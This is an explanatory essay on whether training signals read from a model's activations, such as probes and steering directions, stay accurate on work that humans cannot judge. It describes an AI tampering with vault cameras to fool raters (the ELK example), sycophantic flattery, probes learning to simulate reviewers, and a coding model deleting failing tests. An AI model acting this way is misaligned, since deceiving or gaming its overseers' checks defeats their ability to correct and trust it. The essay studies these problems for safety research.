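# Whether training signals read from a model's internals stay accurate once humans cannot judge its work

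## How readings from inside a model become training signals

Developers train a language model in two broad stages. The model first learns to predict a very large body of text. The second stage, post-training, shapes its behaviour, including how it answers questions, what it refuses, and whether it admits that it does not know something. Post-training works mostly by output grading. The model writes an answer, and a person, a program or another model scores it. An algorithm then adjusts the network to make high-scoring answers more likely.

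Training signals can also come from inside the network. A model computes long lists of numbers as it processes text. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what those numbers represent, can read some concepts from them, such as that a request is harmful or that a user's claim is false. Developers can use these readings in training, but the practice is contentious because training a model against a reading may make that reading less reliable as a later check on the model. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda reports that AI safety researchers commonly consider this "the most forbidden technique", but he argues for studying it anyway.

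### Activations and layers

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. For each token, a layer computes a correction from the token's current vector and those of earlier tokens, then adds it to the token's vector. A token's vector at a particular layer is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

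People cannot interpret an activation just by looking at it, so much of interpretability relies on the working hypothesis that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in the space of activations. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) sets out this hypothesis in its study of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. If the hypothesis is right, how far an activation extends along a concept's direction measures how strongly that concept is present.

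*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of what might be read from a model's internals. A user writes that 18 − 12 is 5 and asks what the model thinks. The model calls the user brilliant and agrees, although it answers 6 when nobody suggests a number. Researchers call this sycophancy, and there are several ways to look for it in the model's activations.

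### A probe, a direction and a label

A probe is a small classifier that takes an activation and returns a score for one concept. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, write the linear version as

q(z) = ⟨z, v⟩ + b

Here z is the activation, v is a list of weights of the same length, and b is a single number. The brackets mean multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. For example, z = (2, −1, 0.5), v = (1, 0, 2) and b = −1 give a score of 2 + 0 + 1 − 1 = 2. For a sycophancy probe, a score above zero would count as sycophantic.

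To find v and b, a researcher collects activations from both kinds of answer. In the arithmetic case, these are replies in which the model gave in to a wrong sum and replies in which it did not. The researcher labels each activation and runs a fitting procedure such as logistic regression, which adjusts v and b until the scores separate the two groups. The datasets are small. Wehner and Fritz (2025), in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity*, fitted each probe on 500 of the model's own responses, with labels from an existing text classifier. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a probe for use as a reward. Its 3,766 labels came from GPT-4o and cost about $2.43. All of these labels record a person's or a model's judgement of an answer.

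A steering direction is a vector that shifts behaviour towards or away from a concept when researchers add it to the activations or remove it. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Take a set D⁺ of examples that show the behaviour and a set D⁻ of examples that do not, average the activations in each, and subtract:

v = (mean of z over D⁺) − (mean of z over D⁻)

Steering replaces z with z + αv while the model runs. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it. When Vennemeyer and colleagues added the direction for sycophantic agreement to a Qwen3 model, it agreed with wrong claims more often, but its rates of praise and of agreement with correct claims barely changed.

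The data are again two contrasting sets, though the prompt can largely determine which set an answer belongs to. In *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), the model answers each question twice, once when told to be an evil assistant and once when told to be a helpful one. A judge model scores how evil each answer is, and the researchers keep only the pairs in which the instructions worked.

A fitted probe contains a vector v as well, and *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reuses that vector for steering. The two recipes can still give different vectors, for a reason that Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain for true and false statements. Transferred to the running example, suppose that

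z = s·θₛ + c·θ_c

where s is the amount of sycophancy, c is the chattiness of the reply, and the directions θₛ and θ_c are not at right angles. If chattiness varies but averages the same in both sets, it cancels in the subtraction and the difference of means points along θₛ. Logistic regression has to tell the sets apart, so it tilts v to reduce interference from chattiness. But the cancellation needs balanced data. If the sycophantic replies are also the chatty ones, chattiness stays in the difference and nothing in the arithmetic reveals it. Vennemeyer and colleagues guarded against this sort of mixing by varying the correctness of the claim and the presence of praise independently.

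Researchers can find features inside a model without first naming a concept to look for. They train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that approximates each activation as a sum of a few vectors, called features, from a very large dictionary. Templeton and colleagues built dictionaries of up to about 34 million features, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. To label a feature, a person or a model reads the passages where it is most active and describes what it responds to. Simon Willison's blog note on *Scaling Monosemanticity* quotes one such description, "sycophantic praise". One would expect that feature to become active when the model calls the user brilliant. Researchers can also turn a feature up, and United Nations University's *Unveiling the Mind of Claude 3 Sonnet* mentions an experiment that set this one to five times its normal level.

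This takes a large amount of ordinary text and something to write the descriptions. *Activation Oracles* (2025) generated explanations for 20,000 features in each dictionary and kept the roughly 15,000 that scored above 80% on a detection test judged by GPT-5 mini. The whole process cost about $1,000. A newer method, described in Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), needs no dictionary. One copy of a model describes an activation in text, and a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from that text. A description scores higher when the rebuilt activation is closer to the original. Anthropic warns that the descriptions can be wrong and that some mention details that were not in the model's input.

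### How a reading enters training

Ordinary post-training looks for a model that earns a high reward r(x, y), where x is the prompt and y the answer, without drifting too far from the model it started as. A number β sets how heavily drift counts. Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomy of Post-Training*, use the known solution to this problem:

π*(y|x) ∝ π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

Here π₀ is the starting model's probability for the answer and π* is the ideal trained model's. The most direct way to use an internal reading is to subtract it from the reward, changing r to r − λs, where s is the probe's score and λ is the strength of the penalty. Under the formula, if the probe measures sycophancy and λ equals β, each extra unit of its score divides an answer's probability relative to the others by about 2.7.

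Papadatos and Freedman (2024) built an early version of this penalty in *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*. They fitted a sycophancy probe to the activations of a reward model, the network that scores a chatbot's answers, and set the penalty's weight, λ, so that the penalty varied about three quarters as much as the reward. A chatbot then wrote up to 32 comments on a poem, and they kept the one with the highest score. Under the ordinary reward, choosing from more candidates made the comments depend more on whether the user had claimed to like the poem. Adding the penalty reduced this dependence. The experiment changed which comment was chosen but didn't update any weights, so it gives little evidence about what longer training against the probe would do.

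Training can also include the reading directly in the loss, the quantity it minimizes. Wehner and Fritz add λ times the probe's estimated probability of toxicity to the usual text-prediction loss. Because the probe is a differentiable formula, the algorithm can calculate which way to move every weight in the network to lower the reading. A reward provides much less detail, since it is a single number for a finished answer. Passing gradients through the probe also creates a second way to reduce the penalty. When the model generates its own training answers, Fel and colleagues split the penalty's gradient into two terms. The first makes high-scoring answers rarer, and the second lowers an answer's score without changing its wording. In the arithmetic case, the first term produces fewer replies of 5, while the second could leave the 5 in place and move only the activation behind it.

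A penalty in the loss can target a concept's presence in the model, which Fel and colleagues call expression. They also penalise reliance, which is how much the output depends on the concept. Penalising only reliance allows a model that screens job applications to represent an applicant's gender, as long as its score does not change with gender.

Developers can use a reading before training to score the examples and remove those that would teach the unwanted trait. *Concept Influence* (2026) uses concept directions inside the model to trace behaviour back to training examples, and removing those examples changed behaviour predictably. Wehner and Fritz used a method close to filtering. They had the model write five replies to each prompt, used a probe to select the least and most toxic, and then applied ordinary preference training with the least toxic reply as the good answer and the most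 toxic as the bad one.

The remaining route changes the activations themselves during fine-tuning, and *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) describes two forms of it. Preventative steering adds the vector for an unwanted trait, such as sycophancy. If the vector already supplies the sycophancy in the training data, there is less pressure on the weights to learn it. The developer removes the vector before release. Concept ablation deletes the unwanted directions at chosen layers, h ← h − QQᵀh, where h is the activation and the columns of Q span those directions. Fine-tuning then has to fit the data without them.

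Written labels help a developer choose which parts of a training update to keep or remove. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from Goodfire, the interpretability company where Fel and colleagues work, gives the example of training a model on mathematics solutions written in pirate-speak. Labels on the features that each update strengthens would let a developer keep the mathematics and discard the pirate-speak. But according to Goodfire, deleting the pirate-speak directions from the update does not work, because the model learns to produce the same speech another way.

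### Frozen and live readers

A probe can read activations from the model being trained or from another network. A live reader uses the current model, whose weights change at every training step. A frozen reader runs the finished answer through a copy of the model saved before training and reads that copy's activations.

If the probe reads a frozen copy of the model that is given only the text, its score can fall only when the text changes. *Breaking the Solver Bottleneck* (2026) computes its rewards on a frozen copy for this reason, and Goodfire ran its hallucination probe the same way. If the probe instead reads the model being trained, the activations can shift even when no gradient passes through the probe, because each update changes the network that produces them. However, a frozen copy's activations show how the old model represents the text, so they may not reflect a consideration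 that shaped the answer without affecting its wording.

A separate choice is whether to keep the probe's weights fixed or refit them as the model trains. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compares the two approaches. A fixed probe can get worse as the model changes, even if the model is not trained against the probe. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026), training on a coding reward lowered a fixed probe's performance from 0.864 to 0.714, while the performance of a probe refitted at each checkpoint fell only to 0.792.

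### What output grading misses

The standard form of output grading is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot is trained to score well on the reward model. The grades can therefore reflect only what those people notice. Papadatos and Freedman call the method remarkably effective for behaviour that is hard to specify, such as avoiding toxic language, but say it tends to worsen sycophancy. This is perhaps because annotators often prefer answers that agree with them, even if they would not ask for a sycophantic assistant.

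Any supervisor who can subtract will catch the error in 18 − 12 = 5. But when supervisors cannot follow a long proof or a security review of a large program, they give the same grade to a correct answer and one that only looks correct. If a convincing answer is easier to produce than a correct one, training will tend to reach the convincing one first. Better data and more careful oversight can delay this problem, and *Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* recommends trying them before interpretability. They stop helping when the supervisor has no way to tell good work from bad.

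Internal readings looked promising because the same behaviour can have different causes. A model may say "I agree" because the user is right or just because the user said so. Vennemeyer and colleagues found that the model's activations differ between these two cases. In early layers, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement nearly coincide, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99, but this falls to about 0.07 by layer 25 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). In the middle layers, their directions separated the two kinds of agreement with an AUROC above 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a detector ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

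Nanda argues that whether a model acted for the right reasons, or only because it was being observed, may be much easier to specify from its internals than from its behaviour. On this view, a supervisor would not need to follow a model's proof, only to read from its internals whether the model was trying to give a correct one.

But Vennemeyer and colleagues could sort the replies only because they knew that 18 − 12 is 6. They also kept only questions that the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt. Nobody can build the two sets that way for a proof that nobody can check. If a signal from a model's activations is fitted and checked on work that supervisors can judge, does it still track the intended motive on work they can't judge, or does it fail in the same places as the grades it was supposed to improve on?

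## What it means for a signal to be grounded

A signal read from activations is grounded if it tracks the concept its designers intended, including on cases the supervisor cannot judge. The supervisor is the person or model whose judgements are used as labels.

To state this more exactly, let c(x) be 1 if the concept is present in case x and 0 if it is absent. Let h(x) be the supervisor's verdict on the case, and let s(x) be the signal's verdict once a cutoff has turned its score into yes or no. The signal is grounded on a set of cases D if

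s(x) = c(x) for nearly all x in D, and also for nearly all x in D where h(x) ≠ c(x)

The second condition is needed because a signal can score well by copying the supervisor. If the supervisor misjudges one case in a hundred, the copy is right 99% of the time but wrong in every case where the supervisor needs correcting. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, make the related point that a reading of a model's knowledge can be useful even if it is no more accurate than other sources, as long as its errors fall on different cases.

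Groundedness depends on D, so a probe could be grounded on school arithmetic but not on cryptography. It also depends on what c is. A reading of activations cannot reveal a fact that the model has no information about, so a truth probe can at best track what the model takes to be true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a football referee who trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they get an offside call wrong, the referee honestly repeats their mistake. The examples below avoid this complication by assuming that the model knows the right answer.

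An ungrounded signal often tracks a stand-in concept, a different variable inside the model that matches the intended one on the labelled examples but differs from it elsewhere. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) re-examines the truth probes published by Marks and Tegmark and includes a likely example. One probe was trained on sentences saying that one number is larger than another. When tested on sentences saying that one number is smaller than another, it scored 0.07 in a 13-billion-parameter model, where guessing gives 0.5. We would expect this if the probe had learned something like "the first number is bigger", which matches truth in the first set and reverses it in the second. In a 70-billion-parameter model, the score was 0.55. Anyone who can compare two numbers will notice this failure, but some stand-ins are much harder to detect.

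### The diamond in the vault

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, describes an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. The vault has many sensors and actuators, and most of the AI's plans are too complicated for people to follow. The AI therefore contains a predictor, a network that takes the current camera footage and a proposed plan and predicts what the camera will show next. The AI learns how people rate such footage and carries out the plan whose predicted footage it expects them to rate highest. Some highly rated plans protect the diamond, while others replace it with a fake or tamper with the camera, producing footage that looks just as good.

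But the predictor must have represented internally that the diamond was gone, or it could not have predicted what a tampered camera would show. Christiano and colleagues call extracting such facts "eliciting latent knowledge". The obvious approach is to train a reporter, an extra output attached to the predictor's internal computation, to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People can label the training scenes if a weak AI operates the vault, because they can easily spot its attempts at tampering.

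Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

- The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at each point in space, the translator finds the point where the diamond is and checks whether that is on the pedestal.
- The human simulator looks only at the footage and the plan, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

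In every training scene the person's belief is correct, so the two reporters give the same answers and have the same loss. When a plan swaps the diamond for a good fake, the translator says the diamond is gone, while the simulator says it is still there.

More scenes of the same kind do not help, because people can reliably label only the scenes they understand, and the simulator is right about all of those. Christiano and colleagues consider getting labels from someone who knows more than the observer, such as a person who operates the vault, tampers with it and then answers questions about what happened. If the operator exploits one of a hundred vulnerabilities in the camera software, an observer who checks three others will see nothing wrong. Training on the operator's labels would then penalize a reporter that copies the observer, but not one that checks everything a person could think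 of. That reporter would still miss an attack based on physics that nobody understands.

They also consider penalizing the simulator for how it works. The simulator has to contain a model of human reasoning, so a penalty on complexity might favour the translator. However, the translator may become more complex as the predictor grows, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. They find counterexamples to each penalty they try, though they are more hopeful about penalties on computation time. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which covers a later round of proposals, considers rewarding reporters whose answers vary more, but points out that a simulator could earn this reward by adding randomness to its answers.

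These counterexamples show that training could produce the simulator, not that it usually would. Christiano and colleagues want a method that works in the worst case, so they reject any method with a conceivable failure. But they find it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer hard ones honestly, since the predictor already has the information and translating it may be the most natural way to answer.

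Friedl and colleagues prove a version of the result for an evaluator who makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere. If training depends only on behaviour and does not favour any of several equally capable systems, it may produce one that simulates the evaluator. The theorem gives no probability for this and does not cover training on activations, but a developer who fits a probe to human labels can face the same choice between two concepts.

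### A thousand labelled claims

Suppose reviewers label 1,000 easy claims as true or false and get 20 wrong. The 20 are popular misconceptions, and the model has learned from its training data both the right answers and what most people believe. Its activations contain one direction for "true" and another for "a reviewer would accept this".

A probe along the first direction matches 980 of the labels, while a probe along the second matches all 1,000 because it also reproduces the errors in them. Fitting selects the probe that agrees most with the labels, which is the second one.

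If that probe were applied to 1,000 hard claims, 300 of which the reviewers would misjudge, it would agree with the reviewers on every claim and so be right on 700 and wrong on 300. The probe for "true" would be right on all 1,000. If the same reviewers checked both probes, they would see 100% agreement from the acceptance probe and 70% from the truth probe, and would conclude that they had been right to choose the acceptance probe.

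The outcome depends on what happens to the 20 wrong labels:

| The 20 wrong labels | Probe for "true" matches | Probe for "a reviewer would accept this" matches | Fitting prefers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left as they are | 980 of 1,000 | 1,000 of 1,000 | "a reviewer would accept this" |
| Removed | 980 of 980 | 980 of 980 | neither |
| Corrected | 1,000 of 1,000 | 980 of 1,000 | "true" |

Correcting only some of the 20 wrong labels can be enough to make the probe read truth instead of acceptance. After k corrections, the truth probe matches 980 + k of the 1,000 labels and the acceptance probe matches 1,000 − k, so the truth probe fits better once at least 11 labels are corrected.

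Those labels have to come from someone who knows better than the reviewers, who believe the misconceptions and would give the same answers if they looked again. An expert could correct the labels, which would rule out a probe that copies the reviewers' mistakes. But the corrected labels would not distinguish a truth probe from one that tracks a third concept, "this expert would accept this", because both match all 1,000. Those two probes would disagree on claims that the expert gets wrong.

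Christiano and colleagues regard errors in the labels as the easier part of the problem. They suggest finding the few training examples that push a reporter most strongly towards simulating people, then relabelling them more carefully or discarding them. They are more worried about the tie, which even corrections from the best available judge cannot break. The result then depends on which concept the fitting procedure finds more easily.

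The example makes two assumptions that may not hold in practice. One is that the errors are predictable. If the 20 wrong labels were random slips, no direction in the activations would predict them, and both probes would match 980 labels. Friedl and colleagues prove that if an evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every fully capable system that does best on the evaluator's feedback simulates the evaluator, whereas unpredictable mistakes may leave the incentive for honesty intact.

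The other assumption is that the model represents what reviewers would accept in a form that a probe can find. If it does not, a simple probe may learn "true" despite the errors. Some evidence suggests that models track what particular people believe and that this affects truth probes. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play 15 historical figures and gave it some false statements that the figure would have believed and some that the figure would have rejected. For all 15, role-play lowered the truth probe's scores less for the falsehoods that the figure would have believed. This shows that a person's beliefs can affect a truth probe's scores, but not that a probe fitted on ordinary labels mainly measures those beliefs.

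### Properties that an ungrounded signal can have

The acceptance probe can also pass several tests that people might take as evidence of groundedness.

On a similar test set, the ungrounded acceptance probe can score higher than the truth probe. If the same reviewers label another 1,000 easy claims and make predictable errors at the same rate, the acceptance probe scores 100% against their labels and the truth probe about 98%.

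Testing probes on a different subject from the one they were fitted on is more informative. In *How High Is 0.6?*, probes fitted on comparisons of numbers scored 0.97 on Spanish–English translations, while a classifier that saw only the wording scored 0.49, which is good evidence that the probes read more than wording. But people can check both translations and number comparisons, so the result doesn't show whether the probes track what is true or what people accept as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) notes that truth probes probably capture an overlap between objective truth and widely accepted belief, and raises the question of how they would perform on systems more intelligent than people.

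A signal is **calibrated** if its probabilities match how often claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives a probability of 0.7 should be true. If half of the hard claims are true, and reviewers misjudge 30% of the true ones and 30% of the false ones, then the acceptance probe can be perfectly calibrated by rescaling it to give 0.7 to every claim they would accept and 0.3 to every claim they would reject. But it would still rank every false claim that reviewers would accept above every true claim that they would reject.

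This rescaling requires knowing the reviewers' error rate on hard claims. Proper scoring rules, which Friedl and colleagues contrast with their own problem, give a forecaster the best expected score for reporting its real probabilities, but they also require the true outcome, which weather forecasters learn the next day. Without outcomes to learn from, confidence can be badly off. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested methods that use no labels, or labels only from an easier task, on a mix of solutions to mathematics problems and political opinions that have no correct answer. The scores should have spread widely on the mathematics and stayed near the middle on the opinions. For every one of these methods, the mathematics accounted for less than 60% of the total spread, where equal confidence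 on both would give 50%.

A direction in a model's activations can have a large, repeatable effect on its behaviour without representing truth. For example, researchers might add the "a reviewer would accept this" direction to the activations and find that the model starts to endorse popular misconceptions. This would show only that the model uses that direction.

Influence and detection also favour different directions. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, compared a range of directions given by

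w ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

Here Δμ is the difference of means, Σ describes how activations vary within each class, and I is the identity matrix. A large λ gives roughly the difference of means, and a small λ corrects more strongly for the variation. The experiments measured how well each direction detected truthfulness or sentiment and how strongly it steered the model, at a fixed level of disturbance to unrelated text. For both concepts in all three models, the best direction for detection was not the best for steering. A strong steering effect is therefore poor evidence that a direction detects a concept accurately.

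A similar gap appears in models' stated confidence. *Not One Belief* (2026) describes earlier work by Kumaran in which a model's stated confidence was a better predictor of whether it would later commit to its answer than of whether the answer was correct.

**Resistance to optimization pressure.** A signal resists optimization if it keeps its meaning when a model is trained to score well on it. Suppose the acceptance probe reads a frozen copy of the model, and no amount of training can produce a text that it scores wrongly. After training, a high score still means that a reviewer would accept the claim, but the model has become very good at writing claims that reviewers accept, including false ones. The human simulator in the vault has the same problem. Even if it keeps predicting people's beliefs correctly, a search for plans that score well will still find plans that deceive them.

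Conversely, a live probe can be grounded before training and drift afterwards, so developers who want to train on a signal need it to be grounded and stay grounded.

### From truth to motive

The same ambiguity arises when developers try to read a model's motive, meaning whatever inside it directs its work towards one outcome rather than another. They might mean to detect "wants to help" but could easily detect "wants to appear helpful to this supervisor" instead.

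Suppose reviewers label 1,000 easy pieces of work according to whether the model was trying to help. In 20 of them, the model praised a weak essay to please its writer, and the reviewers mistook this for sincere encouragement. Suppose also that the model wants to appear helpful whenever it wants to help. A probe for "wants to help" then matches 980 labels, while a probe for "wants to appear helpful to this supervisor" matches all 1,000, so fitting a probe to the labels favors the second. Without those 20 pieces, both probes would fit the labels equally well.

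Friedl and colleagues use the general term goal-environment ambiguity for this tie. A set of training environments is ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is best for both goals in every environment. Being helpful is the best way to appear helpful when a supervisor can see everything that matters. But if the supervisor cannot judge part of the work, a model whose only goal is to appear helpful has no reason to get that part right, and the preferred probe would still give the model a high score.

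Correcting the labels is harder for motives than for claims. An expert can establish that a claim is false, sometimes by experiment. An expert on essays can establish that a model's praise for an essay was undeserved, but the model may have misjudged the essay while sincerely trying to help. Deserved praise does not show the motive either, since the model could have given it whether or not it was trying to help. Better knowledge of the work gives better evidence about the motive, but someone still has to infer the motive.

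Christiano and colleagues avoid this difficulty by restricting their problem to facts about the outside world, such as where the diamond is. They leave out what the AI is "trying" to do and whether it is "lying". So even if a reporter always answered correctly about the diamond, we would not know whether a probe for "wants to help" is grounded. The definition also requires a fact for the signal to track, and a model might have no single motive that corresponds to wanting to help.

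Rewarding a high reading on a probe for "a reviewer would accept this" produces more convincing falsehoods. Training on the wrong probe can also strengthen the motive that the training was supposed to remove. This may happen if a developer rewards a high reading on "wants to appear helpful to this supervisor", believing that it measures a wish to help.

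## The argument that internal signals inherit the limits of output grading

The acceptance probe is wrong wherever its reviewers are wrong. A general argument holds that every signal fitted to labels has the same weakness:

1. Developers fit the signal to labels.
2. The labels come from a supervisor's judgement.
3. Several variables inside the model match those labels.
4. Nothing in the fitting favours the intended variable over the others.
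5. So on cases that the supervisor cannot judge, the signal is no better than the supervisor.

If this argument is right, training on internals is not worthwhile. Developers would get a cheaper grader that misses the same errors as the old one, and they might lose the probe as an independent check on the finished model. But step 5 goes further than the premises support, because the fitting might find the intended variable even if nothing favours it. The premises would show only that developers have no reason to trust the signal on hard cases, not that the signal fails there.

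### A reward for correcting false claims

In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) trained Google's 12-billion-parameter chat model Gemma-3-12B-IT to hallucinate less (state fewer falsehoods as fact). Reinforcement learning needs millions of grades, and looking up every claim is slow and expensive, so they had a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, check a large batch of claims once, then trained probes to predict its verdicts.

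Gemma wrote about 77,000 long answers on subjects such as biography, medicine and law. Gemini picked out nearly 5 million verifiable claims and checked each twice with web search. If the two verdicts disagreed, the claim counted as undecided. Gemini marked about 23% of the claims as unsupported. Gemma then responded to each unsupported claim, and Gemini graded about 660,000 attempts to correct or withdraw one. Only 15% of the corrections fixed the error without adding a new one, while 69% of the retractions withdrew the right thing.

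The training uses four probes fitted to these labels. In one of the paper's examples, the model wrote that Babe Ruth was a 12-time World Series champion.

1. A localisation probe reads the activations token by token and marks the words that make a checkable claim, such as the 12 championships.
2. A classification probe estimates the probability that the claim is a hallucination. The process continues only if the estimate is at least 0.7.
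3. The model in training receives the flagged claim in a separate context and chooses to maintain, retract or correct it. In the example, it wrote that Ruth won seven titles.
4. A reward probe scores the response. There is one for corrections and one for retractions, and both read a frozen copy of the original Gemma.

The original Gemma also judges in writing whether each response is readable and specific. A response that fails these checks receives no reward or a small penalty, whatever its probe score.

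On held-out examples, the classification probe had an AUROC of 0.94 and the other three had 0.88. After 360 training steps, the trained model running with its probes produced 58% fewer hallucinations on the test questions. The probes flagged claims as the model wrote and chose the best of 32 responses to each. About 10 of the 58 percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims without help. Another 35 came from inserting the corrections into the answer, which made the rest of it more accurate, and 13 came from the corrections themselves. The untrained Gemma produced about 31% fewer hallucinations with the same probes and inserted corrections, so a large part of the effect needs no reinforcement learning.

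The saving is easier to attribute to the probes. In the first 300 steps, the algorithm needed grades for about 9.8 million responses. Grading them with Gemini would have cost at least $344,064, at $35 per thousand web searches. The computing time for the probes cost about $3,818, roughly 90 times less. This comparison excludes the one-off cost of labelling the data.

### What a probe adds to a copy of the grader

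Premise 1 holds in this experiment. Prasad and colleagues describe the reward probe as a cheap imitation of an expensive grader. Such an imitation is enough for a developer who wants Gemini's verdicts at a lower price, but not for one who wants to grade work that Gemini cannot judge.

Still, the probe cannot copy Gemini exactly, because Gemini searched the web and the probe has only Gemma's activations. To predict that Gemini will reject the 12 championships, the probe has to use something Gemma already represents, such as uncertainty about the number. It will miss errors that can be detected only with facts Gemma doesn't know. It also won't reproduce any of Gemini's mistakes that Gemma's activations don't predict, which is an advantage.

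*Features as Rewards*, Goodfire's shorter account of the work, suggests several reasons a model might write "12" while its activations contain evidence against it. The model may not be treating the task as factual recall, since people also ask it for fiction. Earlier training may have rewarded fluent but invented answers. Or the part of the network that checks a fact may have little influence on the part that writes the answer.

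The paper compares the probes with Gemma's own written judgement. For each flagged claim, the untrained Gemma wrote 256 responses. Responses chosen using the probes successfully handled about 34% of true hallucinations. The figure was about 22% when Gemma chose by scoring the same responses from 1 to 10, and 17% for a single response chosen without scoring. But the correction probe was trained on almost half a million of Gemini's grades, and the written judge was trained on none. The comparison therefore does not show how much of the advantage came from reading activations and how much came from the grades.

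*Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Xie and colleagues) tested how well small models judge whether an answer meets a particular criterion, using GPT-4o's verdicts as the reference. On science questions, a 1.7-billion-parameter model had an F1 score of 0.443 when it wrote its verdict and 0.835 when a probe read the verdict from its activations. (F1 accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.) Training the model on GPT-4o's verdicts raised the score for its written verdicts to 0.708. On another dataset, which had a more uniform format, the trained model's written verdicts were 90.2% accurate, compared with 87.5% for the probe on the untrained model. So a probe can recover information that a model does not write down, but sometimes training on the same labels teaches the model to write it.

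### Reward models as probes on the last layer

A comment under Nanda's post *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* observes that a reward model with a linear head is basically a probe on the last layer. The usual way of building one, which *Interpreting Preference Models w/ Sparse Autoencoders* describes, bears this out. A developer takes a trained language model and removes its final component, which converts the last activation into scores for some 50,000 possible next tokens. A single list of weights w replaces it, so that the reward is

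r = ⟨z, w⟩

where z is the last activation. Apart from the constant b, this is the formula for a linear probe. The developer then trains the model on people's comparisons of answers, perhaps 100,000 of them.

The comment takes this as a sign that training on probes is practical and need not be a disaster for interpretability, since developers have used reward models for years. But reward models have always read activations, and they still reward flattery when the people who supply the comparisons prefer it. This weakens a common reason for hoping that internal signals will work where output grading fails. If a probe does better than a reward model, it must be for some reason other than that it reads activations.

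One such difference is what the training can change. Reward-model training usually updates the whole network, which can then develop a new variable that predicts the raters' preferences, including their mistakes. A probe on a frozen network can only use variables the network already has.

A live probe might also pick up a consideration that the model never writes down, whereas a reward model receives only the finished text. Prasad and colleagues gave up most of this advantage by running their reward probes on a frozen copy. Their setup is close to a small reward model built on the original Gemma.

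Finally, a probe is usually trained on labels for one named concept, while a reward model is trained on labels for overall preference. But a score named after a concept may not measure that concept. *do reward models encode what their labels claim* examines ArmoRM, a reward model with 19 named scores, each a linear function of the same activation of 4,096 numbers. A second small network weights the scores and adds them into one reward. The original ArmoRM paper validated only this total. The total can be good even if some of the 19 scores don't measure what their names suggest, because the weighting can compensate for them.

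### Where the labels come from

According to premise 2, every label comes from a supervisor's judgement of the work. This fits judged outputs well, since a person or model reads an answer and must be able to tell whether it is correct, helpful or sincere. Even on easy material, judges differ most where standards are vague. Xie and colleagues checked 600 of GPT-4o's verdicts by hand and agreed with about 91% of them, weighted by importance. Most disagreements concerned qualities such as completeness and clarity, and few concerned hard facts.

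A researcher can label a model's work without judging it by controlling the condition that produces it. For example, a researcher who tells a model to hide a flaw in a proof can use that instruction as the label without following the proof, but does need to know that the model obeyed. The contrasting examples are harder to label, because calling them honest assumes that a model with no instruction to deceive is not deceiving anyone. A model that lies on request may also differ internally from one that lies for its own reasons, which matters if the internal signal is used to infer motives.

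In practice, the labels used to train and test internal signals still tend to depend on judgement. *Telling FIBS* (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts labelled for whether the model knowingly said something false. Some come from games that involve deception and others from instructions or pressure to lie. The researchers then filtered the labels extensively with model judges and estimated that 0.74% were wrong, measured against the verdicts of Claude Fable 5. Because this estimate measures disagreement with a strong judge, it misses any errors that the judge shares. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that the field lacks examples that anyone can confidently label as deceptive or honest, and that the proposed workarounds seem valuable but insufficient on their own.

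A program can supply labels when checking an answer is easier than finding it. *How RL Design Determines Whether a Correctness Probe Is Safe* (Yeung and Ramaswamy, 2026) used Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. A few lines of code can verify a solution that the programmer could not have found. The paper's probe for correct solutions reached an AUROC of 0.982 in a small model, but performance collapsed when the probe was added to the reward. The supervisor has to know what counts as success and how to test for it, so a program can label formal proofs this way but not the quality of an essay.

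A program also labels only what it measures. In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a coding model that could cheat, for example by deleting a test that its code failed. They labelled 173,561 attempts at programming problems in two ways. One set of labels marked every attempted shortcut, and the other marked only shortcuts that worked, meaning that the code passed the visible tests and failed hidden ones.

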